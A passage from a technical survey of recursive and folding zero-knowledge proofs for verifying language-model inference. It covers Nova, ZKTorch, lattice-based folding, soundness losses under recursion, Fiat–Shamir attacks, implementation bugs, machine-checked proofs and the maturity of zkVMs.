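The circuit is small because it checks a merge instead of a proof. Kothapalli and colleagues count 20,584 constraints on one of Nova's two curves, of which 12,362 are for multiplying curve points. The total is less than a seventh of the overhead in Halo and less than a hundredth of that in one earlier recursive scheme that needs no secret setup. Merging adds about 2 per cent to a step with a million constraints. Researchers later found a flaw in the first implementation of these checks.

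The last claim still has a witness as long as one step's circuit, so Nova finishes with an ordinary zkSNARK. With about a million constraints per step on a 16-core machine, folding took about one second per step. The final proof took about 25 seconds and cut the data by a factor of 7,400, to between 8 and 9 KB. The prover makes this final proof only once, however many steps the computation has. With Nova's standard commitments, the time to check it grows in proportion to the size of one step. A version based on pairings avoids that growth.

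### How well a transformer folds

Nova can fold two claims together only if they have the same matrices A, B and C. Transformer blocks meet this condition if the model's weights are part of z. If a designer built the weights into the matrices instead, every layer would have a different circuit, and Nova could not fold the layers' claims together. With the weights in z, each step also has to check them against C_W.

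Folding works best when the repeated step is small and passes on little data. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) uses it to prove that a text contains a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a model's owner builds into its word choice. The detector hashes each token with a secret key, compares the result with a threshold, and adds to a count. Every stretch of text uses the same circuit, which passes on little more than the count. By comparison, a GPT-2 Small layer passes on 98,304 numbers for 128 tokens, and a Nova circuit would have to hash them all or open a commitment to them.

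The operations inside a layer also differ from one another. If a provider folds the attention and MLP halves of 64 layers as 128 separate steps, using one circuit that contains both operations, the prover does twice the necessary work because each step uses only one of them. SuperNova, which Kothapalli and Setty published in 2022, avoids this by keeping a separate accumulator for each kind of step. With HyperNova, the prover's work on each step also depends only on the operation used, and several claims can be folded at once. ProtoStar, by Benedikt Bünz and Binyi Chen, supports higher-degree constraints and lookups. A designer could instead put a whole layer into one circuit, so that all 64 steps are the same, but each witness would be larger.

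The choice of constraint format matters even more for the matrix products. In plain R1CS, every multiplication of two private numbers needs its own constraint, and one of the large products in Qwen2.5-32B contains 580 billion multiplications. To check H′ = H·W with far fewer multiplications, a verifier can pick a random vector v and check H′v = H·(Wv), which involves only matrix-vector products. But the verifier must pick v after the prover has committed to the matrices, and Nova's circuits don't support such a challenge. *Folding Custom Gates with Verifier Input* (Vark and Zhang, 2024) extends Nova's method to constraints that use extra challenges. The paper applies this method in Origami, which Vark and Zhang believe is the first folding scheme for lookups.

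At each step, Nova's prover also has to commit to T, which has one entry per constraint. *NeutronNova* (2026) removes such extra commitments, so the prover spends most of its time committing to the witness itself. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes Collapse, a scheme for folding a neural network layer by layer, even when the layers have different constraints. It leaves open how to combine Collapse with NeutronNova's faster method.

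Wide layers remain a problem for all of these schemes, because the accumulator is as large as the largest step. Wang's estimate of a billion constraints for GPT-2 Small is about 83 million per layer. At Nova's measured speeds, folding the twelve layers would take about 17 minutes and the final proof another 33. A witness with one 32-byte value per constraint would fill 2.7 GB, and the error vector would fill another 2.7 GB. These numbers are probably too low, since Wang's circuits use lookup tables and R1CS has none. For one layer of Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's prover commits to about 1.8 billion values, which would fill 58 GB at 32 bytes each.

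Folding also removes one advantage of integer models. Their activations often fit in 8 bits, and provers can commit to small numbers quickly. But once the prover multiplies an activation by a random 254-bit number, the result fills 32 bytes. Splitting each layer into smaller steps makes the accumulator smaller, but each extra split requires another merge and another link.

### ZKTorch folds proofs of individual operations

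*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) compiles 61 types of neural-network layer into combinations of 20 basic blocks, such as addition, matrix multiplication and table lookup. Each block has its own short protocol, which avoids large general circuits. The prover links the blocks through shared commitments, as in NanoZK, but uses KZG commitments and compresses the proofs by folding.

Verifying most of these blocks requires computing pairings, which can multiply two committed values without revealing them. Recursive verification would put the pairings inside a circuit. According to the technical note *emulated pairing*, a single pairing on BN254, the curve ZKTorch uses, takes about 1.39 million constraints. That is nearly 70 times as many as Nova's entire merging circuit. *Mira* (Beal and Fisch, 2024) instead folds the pairing equations directly. As in Nova, each equation gets an extra factor,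 which corresponds to u, and an error term.

Mira can only add new proofs to an accumulator one at a time. Chen and colleagues changed it so that two accumulators can merge. They treat a new proof as an accumulator whose extra factor is 1 and whose error is 0, so the same formulas cover every case. In the toy example, with r = 2, the pairs (4, 16) and (1, 1) fold into x = 6, y = 18, u = 3 and E = −18. Merging this accumulator with the earlier one, again with r = 2, gives x = 29, y = 85, u = 12 and E = −179. The result is correct, since 29² = 12·85 − 179 = 841. A thousand proofs still need 999 merges, but arranging the merges in a tree takes only ten rounds if enough processors are available.

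Chen and colleagues measured both versions on a server with 64 threads and 4 TB of memory. The checking times and proof sizes are for the version with parallel merging.

| Model | Input | Proving, one at a time | Proving, in parallel | Speedup | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1 token | 5,976 s | 2,646 s | 2.3 | 100.1 s | 22.85 MB |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 2 tokens | 8,663 s | 1,398 s | 6.2 | 62.6 s | 6.54 MB |
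| BERT (110 million parameters) | 1 token | 1,118 s | 880 s | 1.3 | 26.7 s | 4.88 MB |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 224 × 224 pixels | 12,313 s | 6,271 s | 2.0 | 62.8 s | 85 KB |

The advertised speedup of up to six times is thus for GPT-J, and the gain for LLaMA-2-7B is much smaller. On the same hardware, ZKTorch took 599 seconds for GPT-2, about six times as fast as ZKML, an earlier general-purpose system that took 3,601 seconds. Still, ZKTorch's 44 minutes for one token is far slower than Sable, even allowing for Sable's use of a graphics card and lack of zero knowledge.

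The claim that ZKTorch's proofs are at least three times smaller than those of specialized protocols is based on image models. ZKTorch's proof for ResNet-50 is 85 KB, while zkCNN's proof for a different image network is more than 304 KB. For the language model Llama-2-7B, however, zkLLM's proof is about 125 times smaller than ZKTorch's. Chen and colleagues leave zkLLM out of their comparison because it runs on a graphics card, but the hardware doesn't affect the size of a proof.

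Part of the explanation may be that only 13 of the 20 basic blocks can fold. The others handle division, remainders, true-or-false values, maxima, copying and sorting, and each use adds a separate proof. ZKTorch's softmax uses the maxima block to find the largest score in each row, so a language model may need many separate proofs. The compiler's effect is consistent with this explanation. It rearranges models to avoid resource-intensive blocks, especially copying, which reduced the GPT-J proof from 115 MB to 6.5 MB and the BERT proof from 155 MB to 4.9 MB.

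### What ZKTorch's verifier still checks

Chen and colleagues divide the verification of folded blocks between an accumulation verifier, which checks the merges, and a decider, which checks the final result. Together with the unfolded blocks, this leaves the following work:

- For every new proof that enters a merge, the verifier recomputes the challenges from the proof's commitments.
- For every merge, it hashes the two accumulators and the committed cross terms to get the random multiplier. It then checks that the new accumulator's commitments, public inputs, challenges, extra factor and error are the correct combination of the old ones.
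- For every final accumulator, the decider checks the relaxed pairing equations once. Different kinds of block have separate accumulators, so a network made of matrix products, lookups and additions ends with three.
- For every block that can't fold, the verifier checks a separate proof.

The client must also check that the blocks' commitments match the model's wiring and the registered weights. It needs the original commitments for this, because an accumulator contains only a mixture of them.

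The paper describes no circuit that proves the merges, so the client must check them. The timings are consistent with this reading. For LLaMA-2-7B, running the merges in parallel cut the checking time from 206 to 100 seconds without changing the size of the final proof. A client that checked only the final accumulators would have gained little from this. Even at 100 seconds, verification takes far longer than generating the token.

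The reported sizes seem to leave out some of the data for these checks. After ResNet-50's first layer, the activation has 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions, and ZKTorch commits to each one separately. At 32 bytes each, the commitments alone would take about 400 KB, but the reported proof is only 85 KB. ZKTorch shows that folding can combine most of a large model's operations, but it doesn't yet give the client one short proof that is quick to check. To do that, it would need a circuit for the merges, as in Nova, and a way to handle the seven other blocks.

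### Folding to hide a proof

Folding can also add zero knowledge to a proof whose parts are already linked. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) links a model's operations with sumchecks, whose messages reveal information about the witness. The prover therefore sends commitments to those messages instead. To show that the hidden messages would have satisfied the verifier, it writes the verifier's arithmetic as a small R1CS circuit and folds the actual claim about this circuit with a random one.

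For example, to hide the pair (2, 4), the prover could choose x₂ = 9, y₂ = 1 and u₂ = 3 at random and compute E₂ = 81 − 3·1 = 78, which makes the relaxed equation true. With r = 5, the folded value is x = 2 + 5·9 = 47. The verifier can see 47 and check the folded equation, but learns nothing about the 2, because any other starting value could also give 47 with a different x₂.

The circuit is small because each round of a sumcheck adds only a few constraints. A sumcheck with 13 rounds of quadratic polynomials, like the one for the large product in Qwen2.5-32B, needs 39 constraints. Benno and colleagues report about 38 seconds for a GPT-2 proof on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The stages they list add up to that total but don't include folding, so readers can't tell how much time the hiding takes.

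### Folding without elliptic curves

Nova, HyperNova and Mira all rely on elliptic curves, so they need large fields and wouldn't withstand a large quantum computer. Many newer schemes therefore use lattice-based commitments. Adding two of these still gives a commitment to the sum of their values, but a commitment binds the prover only if the values in it are small.

A toy lattice commitment commits to two numbers a and b with 3a + 5b modulo 17. If a and b can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3, all 16 possible pairs have different commitments. The pair (1, 2) gives 13 and the pair (3, 1) gives 14. Folding them with r = 5 produces (16, 7), whose commitment is 15, the same as 13 + 5·14 modulo 17. But 16 and 7 are outside the allowed range, and the commitment no longer binds, because (0, 3) also gives 15. Real lattice commitments are much longer and do have collisions between small vectors, but nobody knows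 a practical way to find them.

The prover can bring the numbers back under the limit by writing them in base 4. Since 16 = 0 + 0·4 + 1·16 and 7 = 3 + 1·4, the pair (16, 7) splits into (0, 3), (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are small again. The prover must also show that every piece is small, because otherwise it could cheat by using large ones.

LatticeFold (Dan Boneh and Binyi Chen) uses such range proofs on all the witnesses, which slows down its prover. *LatticeFold+* (Boneh and Chen, 2025) presents a faster and simpler version. *Improving LatticeFold+ with ℓ2-norm Checks* (Osadnik, 2026) reports that range checks still account for most of that prover's work. It replaces the limit on each entry with a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole vector, which the verifier can test through random projections.

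The schemes in Nguyen and Setty (2026), *Neo and SuperNeo*, are better suited to integer models. They work over small fields, and committing to values with fewer bits takes less computation, so 8-bit weights and activations need less than full-size field elements. Neo requires circuits that apply the same constraints to many sets of data in parallel, while SuperNeo also handles general circuits.

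In hash-based folding, the verifier can't combine two commitments by itself because it can't compute the hash of a sum from the hashes of its parts. In Arc, a scheme based on error-correcting codes, the prover instead makes a new commitment to the folded vector. The verifier then opens the two original vectors and the folded one at random positions and checks that the entries add up. As in Sable, the code keeps the number of openings modest. But every opening needs a Merkle path, and Nguyen and Setty point out that this makes the circuit for the merges large. Sable's commitments are also hash-based, so its prover can't use Nova's merging method, which takes little computation.

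None of these lattice- or hash-based schemes appears to have been used to prove a neural network's inference. The closest attempt is *LatticeBlindFold* (Dall'Ava, 2026), which is motivated by Jolt Atlas and adapts SuperNeo so that it could hide a proof's messages in the same way. Dall'Ava finds that the messages of almost every folding scheme since Nova reveal something about the witnesses. This is harmless if the merges stay on the provider's machine and a final zero-knowledge proof covers them, but it means these schemes can't be used to hide another proof's messages. Hiding the messages requires splitting the vectors into 26 to 31 digits, compared with a small fixed number in SuperNeo. The construction covers a single interactive step and lacks a decider for the resulting claims and a way to repeat the step recursively.

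## Security losses and failures in composed proofs

The client of a recursive or folded system sees only the last proof, so a security argument has to work back from it to the weights and activations of every layer. Each level of composition weakens this argument, at least in theory. Hash functions cause a separate problem because security proofs assume they are ideal, but a recursive circuit has to contain a real one. The known failures in working systems, however, mostly came from missing checks in code.

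### Extraction through many levels

In the tree of 128 sub-proofs, the knowledge extractor for the top merge turns the provider's program into a larger one that outputs the two proofs that were merged. Applying the extractor again, with this larger program as the prover, gives the proofs one level down. Reaching the sub-proofs takes seven rounds, and extracting the weights and activations takes one more.

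Chiesa, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors*, explain how quickly extractors can grow with each level of composition. The usual security definition guarantees only that a prover of size n has an extractor of size at most n^c, for some constant c. After d levels, this bound becomes n^(c^d). If c is 2, the bound for the tree's seven levels is n^128. Merging the same sub-proofs in a chain takes 127 levels, which raises the bound to n^(2^127).

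Even an extractor that reruns the prover only a few times has this problem. Nova's extractor needs three runs with different challenges. If each level triples the work, the tree's 7 levels need 3^7 = 2,187 runs, or about 2^11, while the chain's 127 levels need 3^127, or about 2^201. The security argument turns a successful cheat into a method for computing discrete logarithms. The best general methods already do this in about 2^127 steps on a curve with 255-bit numbers, so a method that takes 2^201 steps doesn't contradict the assumption that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. The argument therefore gives no security guarantee for the chain, and it loses about 11 bits of security for the tree.

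General theorems cover only a constant number of levels for this reason. For many proof systems, nobody knows the value of c, because the security proof assumes that an extractor exists instead of constructing one. Chiesa and colleagues report that developers usually choose parameters that make a single proof secure, then assume that the recursive system is equally secure. A weak bound is a reason besides speed to prefer shallow trees to long chains, although it doesn't give a cheating provider a way to forge anything.

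Hash-based proofs allow a much better extractor, called a straight-line extractor, which never reruns the prover. Suppose the hash is a random oracle, which a prover can evaluate only by querying it on one input at a time. A prover that commits to weights with a Merkle tree must have queried the oracle on every leaf, so the extractor can read the weights from the list of queries.

Chiesa and colleagues prove that with a straight-line extractor, the soundness error of the whole composed proof is no larger than that of a single proof, no matter how many merges there are. Earlier bounds multiplied the error by the number of merges, which means a loss of seven bits of security for 127 merges. The theorem applies only if the proof system can prove statements about computations that themselves query the oracle, which is a demanding condition. It is needed because the verifier inside a merging circuit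 queries the oracle.

### An ideal hash and a real circuit

No proof system can meet that condition with an ordinary random oracle and keep its proofs succinct. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves this even for interactive protocols and for provers with limited computing power.

The result relies on a simple cheat. Suppose a computation queries the oracle at a million places and its output depends on every answer. A cheating prover picks one of these places at random, pretends that the oracle gives a different answer there, and otherwise follows the honest prover's instructions. The resulting proof would be valid for an oracle that differed only at that place. The verifier can detect the change only by querying that place, and 1,000 queries have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including it. To catch the cheat reliably, the verifier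 would need to make almost as many queries as the computation does.

A real hash function blocks this cheat. The circuit contains equations for every step of BLAKE3 or Poseidon, so the prover can't change the output for a single input. Recursion depends on this, but a hash function defined by equations is not a random oracle. The security proof for the inner proofs assumes a random oracle, so it doesn't carry over to the composed proof.

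Valiant conjectured that random oracles would not be enough for incrementally verifiable computation. Hall-Andersen and Nielsen later proved this for systems that are zero-knowledge and can take in a long witness piece by piece. A recursive prover that hides a model's weights and reads them layer by layer would be such a system. Barbara and colleagues note that Hall-Andersen and Nielsen's result assumes a suitable commitment scheme, and that the general case is still open. Barbara and colleagues' theorem rules out only systems whose steps may query the oracle.

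One response is to change the ideal model. *Proof-Carrying Data From Arithmetized Random Oracles* gives all parties an oracle and an idealized version of the hash function's equations. Maller, Mohnblatt and Zapico (2025) propose another model, the Open-and-Sign Random Oracle Model, to deal with both the oracle calls and the growth in extraction time. Barbara and colleagues write that the older alternatives are less efficient than a plain random oracle and harder to replace with a real function.

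Chiesa and colleagues offer a different argument for the hash-based systems already in use. They consider a version of recursion whose circuits don't compute any hashes. The proof instead lists every hash input with its output, and the final verifier checks the list against the oracle. Their theorem applies to this proof, which is too long for the impossibility result to cover. They conjecture that attacks on the real, short proof work no better than attacks on the long one. If so, a hash-based recursive proof is about as secure as the proofs inside it, and developers' usual practice is sound. The argument doesn't cover pairing-based systems that assume an extractor exists, such as the first implementation by Ben-Sasson and colleagues.

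The impossibility results show which arguments cannot justify ordinary recursion, but they don't lead to an attack on it. A real attack appeared in 2025, and it uses a circuit that computes a hash.

### Proving false statements through Fiat–Shamir

Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked proof systems that apply the Fiat–Shamir transform to GKR, a layer-by-layer protocol that many provers for neural networks use. Their attack works with any hash function.

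*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) explains attacks of this type with a toy protocol. A prover claims to know a secret w for which a circuit C outputs y. It commits to w, receives a random challenge ρ, and then reveals C and w. The verifier accepts if C outputs either y or ρ. The second condition is harmless with a live verifier because the prover has to fix C and w before it sees ρ. If ρ has 128 bits, the chance that C outputs it is 2^−128.

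With the Fiat–Shamir transform, ρ is the hash of the prover's earlier messages, and the hash function is public. The cheating prover therefore designs a circuit that takes w, computes the commitment to w, hashes it as the verifier does, and outputs the result. This output always equals ρ, so the verifier accepts the claim for any y.

GKR has no such explicit rule, but it has a natural equivalent. In the matrix example, a false polynomial could agree with the true one at most at two values of t, and a random challenge was very unlikely to be one of them. A circuit that computes its own challenge can set its values so that the false claim and the true one agree at that point. Khovratovich and colleagues showed that for every circuit and every desired output, a cheater can build another circuit that computes the same function and then prove that it gives the desired output, so knowing what function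 a circuit computes does not protect against this attack.

The attack requires that the cheater can choose the circuit and that the circuit can compute the Fiat–Shamir hash. A fixed public model normally meets neither condition. The layers of Qwen2.5-32B don't compute BLAKE3, and Sable adds a digest of the whole circuit description to the transcript before anything else. Solberg requires the client to get this digest from a public registry, never from the server. A merging circuit does compute the hash, but it can be the same for all users, so auditors can inspect it once.

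The danger is greater when the provider writes the program to be proved. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to systems that turn a program into R1CS equations, including variants of the proof systems Spartan and Aurora. The attack works whenever a protocol lets a cheater first write a transcript that the verifier would accept and only then settle the statement. A compiler that translates a model file into a circuit could create this situation, especially if the provider supplies the file and keeps the architecture secret, as in the system of Cong and colleagues. Fenzi fixes the problem by computing the first challenge from the generated equations instead of the program, and proves that this makes the system as sound as the underlying protocol is for equations that didn't come from a program.

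Khovratovich and colleagues suggested allowing only circuits that are too simple to compute the hash that gives the challenge. Arnon and Yogev consider this impractical, because good hash functions are small and provers exist to handle large circuits. They propose adding a puzzle instead. The prover hashes its messages to get the puzzle, solves it, and includes the solution in the hash that gives the challenge. The puzzle takes too long for the circuit to solve, but a solution is quick to check. A cheater can't include the solution in the witness, because the puzzle depends on the commitment to that witness.

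They prove that this defence works in a model where the circuit can query the oracle, but only for protocols with three messages. A Sable proof has about 506,000 challenges, and solving a puzzle harder to compute than the model's own circuit before each one would be far too slow. A practical version for such proofs would have to use very few puzzles. Sable already has two proofs of work, but their purpose is to make each attempt at cheating take more computation.

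Arnon and Yogev call the attack particularly alarming because it threatens systems that secure blockchain networks. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls it exciting theory but doesn't expect practical attacks, since the situations the attack needs are "still highly contrived". The second view fits the evidence better for a proof about one published architecture, but it fits less well for a general-purpose prover that accepts anybody's program.

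### How the error adds up

NanoZK's bound adds the errors of all its sub-proofs. Doing the same for Sable's 506,000 challenges would lose 19 bits. Solberg's bound avoids this loss because it multiplies the prover's number of hashes by the largest error of any single step, not by the sum of all the errors. To escape from a false claim, a cheating prover has to get a lucky challenge at some step, and each new challenge requires it to compute at least one hash. These are the most important steps:

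| Step | Error per attempt | Error with proof of work |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries to the committed columns | 2^−73.4 | 2^−103.4 |
| Table lookups | 2^−92.9 | 2^−103.9 |
| One round of sumcheck | 2^−119.7 | none used |
| Combining the columns into one | 2^−163.6 | none used |

Before the verifier's queries, the prover must do a proof of work by searching for a number with a rare hash, which takes about 2^30 tries. A cheater who wants different queries must repeat this search, so it adds 30 bits to the security of the queries, which would otherwise be only 73 bits.

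A recursive layer adds its own error to that of the main proof. If this outer proof had an error of 2^−100, the total would be about 2^−99.9. The weaker layer determines the total error, so a very secure main proof would bring little benefit inside a weak outer one.

The figure for the queries depends on a theorem about error-correcting codes. An honest prover's columns are codewords, the valid outputs of the code. To save work, the verifier combines all the columns with random multipliers and tests only the combination. This is safe if one bad column almost always makes the combination bad too. Mathematicians call theorems that guarantee this proximity gaps. For the code in Sable, they have proved one for columns that differ from every codeword in up to about 29 per cent of places. A single query then misses the cheat with probability about 0.717, including a small safety margin, and 153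 queries all miss it with probability 2^−73.4.

Many designers assumed that the same result holds up to almost 50 per cent. A query would then miss only half the time, and 74 queries would be enough instead of 153. In 2025 Crites and Stewart disproved three conjectures of this kind. According to a summary of their paper, *[CS25] On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, this affects nearly two dozen zero-knowledge virtual machines, or zkVMs, which prove that ordinary programs ran correctly. The counterexamples are close to the 50 per cent limit and don't affect the proven range. Fenzi and Sanso (2025), in *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*, also find less security than expected in proofs over small fields.

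Sable's field is small too, but Solberg uses only the proven range. Sable adds shorter columns partway through the test and commits to only every second stage of it. Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers this exact combination, and the argument joins several known theorems instead. The affected term is 2^−163.6, so it would have to be wrong by 60 bits to become the weakest step.

Developers who relied on the conjectures can switch to the proven range by making more queries, but each query requires more computation with recursion. Of the 4.22 million BLAKE3 compressions in Sable's verifier, 2.50 million are for Merkle trees, and that number grows with the number of queries. Using 74 queries instead of 153 would remove about 1.3 million compressions, nearly a third of all the hashing in the first recursive layer.

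### Which proofs have to hide the weights

Only proofs that leave the provider's machines need to be zero-knowledge. If the provider rents other machines to merge the sub-proofs, the sub-proofs must be zero-knowledge too.

Without zero knowledge, a client can collect encoded values of the weights from successive proofs. Enough of these values reveal a whole column of weights, just as two values of the line 10 − 4t revealed the entries 10 and 6. Sable encodes a column of about 8.4 million weights as 16.8 million values, and any half of them are enough to recover the column.

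Every Sable proof opens each weight column at 153 random places out of 2^22, revealing four values at each place. After T proofs, a client has seen about 1 − e^(−153·T/2^22) of the places, which reaches one half at T = 19,000. A single graphics card that makes a proof every 92.5 seconds would produce that many in about 20 days. Longer weight columns would leak more slowly, but splitting a bigger model into more columns of the same length would not slow the leak, because every proof opens every column. Solberg therefore recommends the current system only for models whose weights are already public.

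Hiding the weights also weakens soundness unless the provider proves that they are in range. Sable's equations are reliable only if every weight lies between −127 and 127, since larger values could make sums wrap round in the field. Anyone can check the range for an open model by recomputing the commitment, but a closed model's client has only a commitment made by the provider, whom the client doesn't trust. Solberg suggests a single range proof for each model release. It would need about 33 billion lookups, less than 5 per cent of the number in one proof for 16,384 tokens, but Solberg hasn't built it.

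Zero knowledge may add little to the proving time. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a compiler by Succinct that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs of the same general type as Sable. VEIL separates the algebraic messages, such as sumcheck polynomials, from the data that the prover hashes. It masks the hashed data with random values and puts the much smaller algebraic part inside another zero-knowledge proof. This increases the prover's work by about 3 per cent. At that rate, Sable's proof for Qwen2.5-32B would take less than three seconds longer, although nobody has reported trying VEIL with Sable. Solberg's plan needs even less masking because it masks only the outer layers.

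### Missing checks in real systems

In 2023 Wilson Nguyen, Dan Boneh and Srinath Setty found a flaw in the original implementation of Nova. Nova's published security proof used one elliptic curve, but the code used a cycle of two, which nobody had proved secure. The code's verifier accepted claims that the prover had never linked to a real computation. They forged a proof of 2^75 steps of a slow function in a fraction of a second. They also repaired the design and proved it secure.

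A later bug in SP1, Succinct's zkVM, broke another condition for a single statement, that the proof covers the whole computation. SP1 divides a long program into pieces and merges their proofs, and a flag marks whether the merged proof is complete. In 2025 Succinct disclosed that some of its recursion circuits didn't fully constrain this flag, so a prover might have passed off part of a computation as the whole. For a language model, the same mistake would let a provider leave out layers.

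Errors in the Fiat–Shamir transform can be just as damaging. In *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs*, Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov describe a deployed verifier that computed its last challenge without including all the prover's messages. The verifier used this challenge as a multiplier to combine several equations into one, so a prover that knew it in advance could make the errors cancel. If the challenge is 5, for example, the prover can make the first equation wrong by 5 and the second wrong by −1, and the combined error is 5 + 5·(−1) = 0. Recursive systems repeat the transform at every level, so they have many more places for such a mistake.

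Missing equations are another common source of forgeries. In the rounding example, where 37 divided by 8 gives 4, a lookup limits the remainder to between 0 and 7. Without the lookup, a prover could claim that the quotient is 3 and the remainder 13, or choose any other quotient and adjust the remainder to match. The prover could then use the false quotient to influence the rest of the model's computation.

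*Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers are tempted to remove such checks. Compilers add checks to each operation separately, and many of these checks repeat what another layer already guarantees. In circuits from two widely used compilers, the paper's tool could safely remove 25.5 per cent of the constraints on average and 48.7 per cent at most. This cut average proving time by a third.

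Removing checks one at a time by hand is risky because two checks can each look unnecessary when the other is present. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10 and limits both x and y to between 0 and 10. Either limit follows from the other limit and the sum, but if both are removed, x = 1,000 and y = −990 would pass. The two checks can be several layers apart. If a designer removes one and then splits the model between those layers, the remaining check protects the other part only if the sub-proofs are correctly linked.

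### What machine-checked proofs cover

FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that their protocol is sound and zero-knowledge and accepts honest proofs. They also wrote a second verifier in Lean, which provably accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. Help Net Security reports that this verifier is slow and serves as a reference. It agreed with the fast C++ verifier on every test proof, but nobody has proved that the two always agree.

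The developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so reviewers have to compare them by hand. The prover is not formally verified. This doesn't affect soundness, because the theorem already allows for a prover that runs any program. Zero knowledge, however, depends on the honest prover adding fresh random masks in the right places, and a bug there could leak weights while every proof still verified.

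Dalal reports on similar work for VEIL, whose security argument takes up about thirty pages. Claude wrote most of the Lean proofs on its own. The project took roughly one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas such projects typically take ten times as long. Formalizing the proofs revealed that one protocol's zero-knowledge guarantee was slightly weaker than the paper claimed. This made no difference in practice, because the Fiat–Shamir transform weakens the guarantee in the same way.

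Writing the definitions was harder than proving the theorems. Lean can check that a proof matches its theorem, but people have to check that the theorem states what they intended. Claude sometimes swapped "for all" and "there exists", and it defined cheating provers that remembered less than a real attacker would. A theorem that covers only these weaker provers could be true and still leave the system open to attack. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions themselves and use the model only for the proofs.

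The circuit in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) checks a path through a Merkle tree, where the output of each hash must equal an input of the next. An honest program that fills in the circuit always makes these values equal, so a theorem that considers only inputs from this program would still hold if the circuit lacked the equality check. Kim instead proves that every accepted input, including one from a cheating prover, contains a valid path, and this proof needs the equality check. A theorem about linked proofs of a split model would likewise have to allow boundary activations that no honest run would produce.

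Isabelle checks only part of Kim's argument, and the rest is on paper. The result also assumes that the hash function's circuits are correct and that the challenges are truly random, so it doesn't cover the Fiat–Shamir transform. Other projects cover different parts. Kim describes complexitylib, a Lean library with a soundness proof for GKR, and GordieHowe, which also proves that its compiled circuits enforce the intended checks. A third project, for the proof system Longfellow, models the non-interactive verifier but assumes the circuit is correct.

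## How mature the recursive frameworks are

A recursive framework can be mature in some respects and not in others. The main criteria are how large a computation it has proved, whether the code covers the whole job, how long the final proof is, what hardware the prover needs, whether outsiders have reviewed the code, and whether anyone relies on it in production. A provider with a secret model also needs zero knowledge, and proofs that must stay convincing for decades need security against quantum computers. The provers that blockchain companies build for ordinary programs do well on most of these criteria, but recursive provers for neural networks are far behind.

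### How a virtual machine splits a program

The circuits of a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) describe a simple processor, usually one that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set with a few dozen basic instructions. A developer writes the program in an ordinary language such as Rust and compiles it for this processor. Because the circuits check the processor's instructions, they stay the same for every program. The 2014 implementation by Ben-Sasson and colleagues already worked this way, with one recursive step per instruction. Current machines put many instructions, often millions, into each proof and use recursion only to merge the proofs:

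1. The machine runs the program and cuts the run into segments of, say, four million instructions. At every cut it records the position of the next instruction and a commitment to the contents of memory.
2. For each segment, the prover fills in tables with a row for every instruction. Additions, memory accesses and other kinds of instruction have separate tables, and lookups ensure that a result in one table is the value that another table uses.
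3. Different graphics cards prove different segments at the same time.
4. A merging circuit verifies the proofs of two neighbouring segments and checks that the second starts from the state in which the first ended. Further merges leave a single proof.
5. A last recursive layer, with settings that favour a short proof over fast proving, shrinks the result.

If the toy model ran on such a machine with one instruction per segment, the first segment would end with 10 in memory. The second would have to start from the same memory, so the provider couldn't replace the 10 with a 4. The memory commitment has the same role as the boundary commitment between two layers.

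Proving a heavy operation one instruction at a time is slow, so zkVMs contain special circuits, often called precompiles, for functions such as hashing. When a program calls one of these functions, its circuit proves the call directly.

A pairing-based system can also produce the final proof. This makes the proof only a few hundred bytes long but requires a secret setup. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) asks for proofs under 300 KiB and excludes final proofs that need such a setup from its definition of real-time proving.

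### Ethereum blocks in real time

Ethereum is the main test for these machines. Every validator currently re-executes every transaction. The Ethereum Foundation's *Scaling Ethereum Without Compromise* describes an alternative in which one prover runs the block and the validators only check its proof. A new block appears every 12 seconds, so the prover has to finish faster than that.

In October 2025, the zkVM Pico Prism proved 99.6 per cent of Ethereum blocks in under 12 seconds and 96.8 per cent in under 10, according to ForkLog's *New Scaling Technology Brings Ethereum Closer to 10,000 TPS*. It averaged 6.9 seconds on 64 RTX 5090 graphics cards. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reports 99.7 per cent in under 12 seconds and 95.4 per cent in under 10 on 16 cards. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) says that, across the field, proving time had dropped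 from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and costs had fallen by a factor of 45.

The 2026 figures are better still. The company Axiom tested its OpenVM 2.0 Beta on 7,200 blocks. With 16 cards, it averaged 4.7 seconds per block, and 99 per cent of the blocks took at most 7.9 seconds. That is about 75 card-seconds per block, compared with 442 for Pico Prism a few months earlier, though on different blocks.

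Adding more cards brings diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 16 cards cut OpenVM's average time only from 6.5 to 4.7 seconds. If part of that time divides evenly among the cards and the rest is fixed, the fixed part is about 3 seconds. Much of it is probably spent running the program and computing the top levels of the merging tree, since few cards can share that work. Later software improvements therefore matter more than larger clusters. Axiom reports that its 2.1 Preview needs 4 cards where the earlier version needed 16.

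RISC Zero, another zkVM, has passed all 47 of the Ethereum Foundation's readiness tests, as has OpenVM. Both can run the Ethereum clients Reth and Ethrex, but most other clients aren't ready for proofs. Pico Prism's successor also uses 16 cards, according to ethpanda's *你的钱包真的在验证以太坊吗?*.

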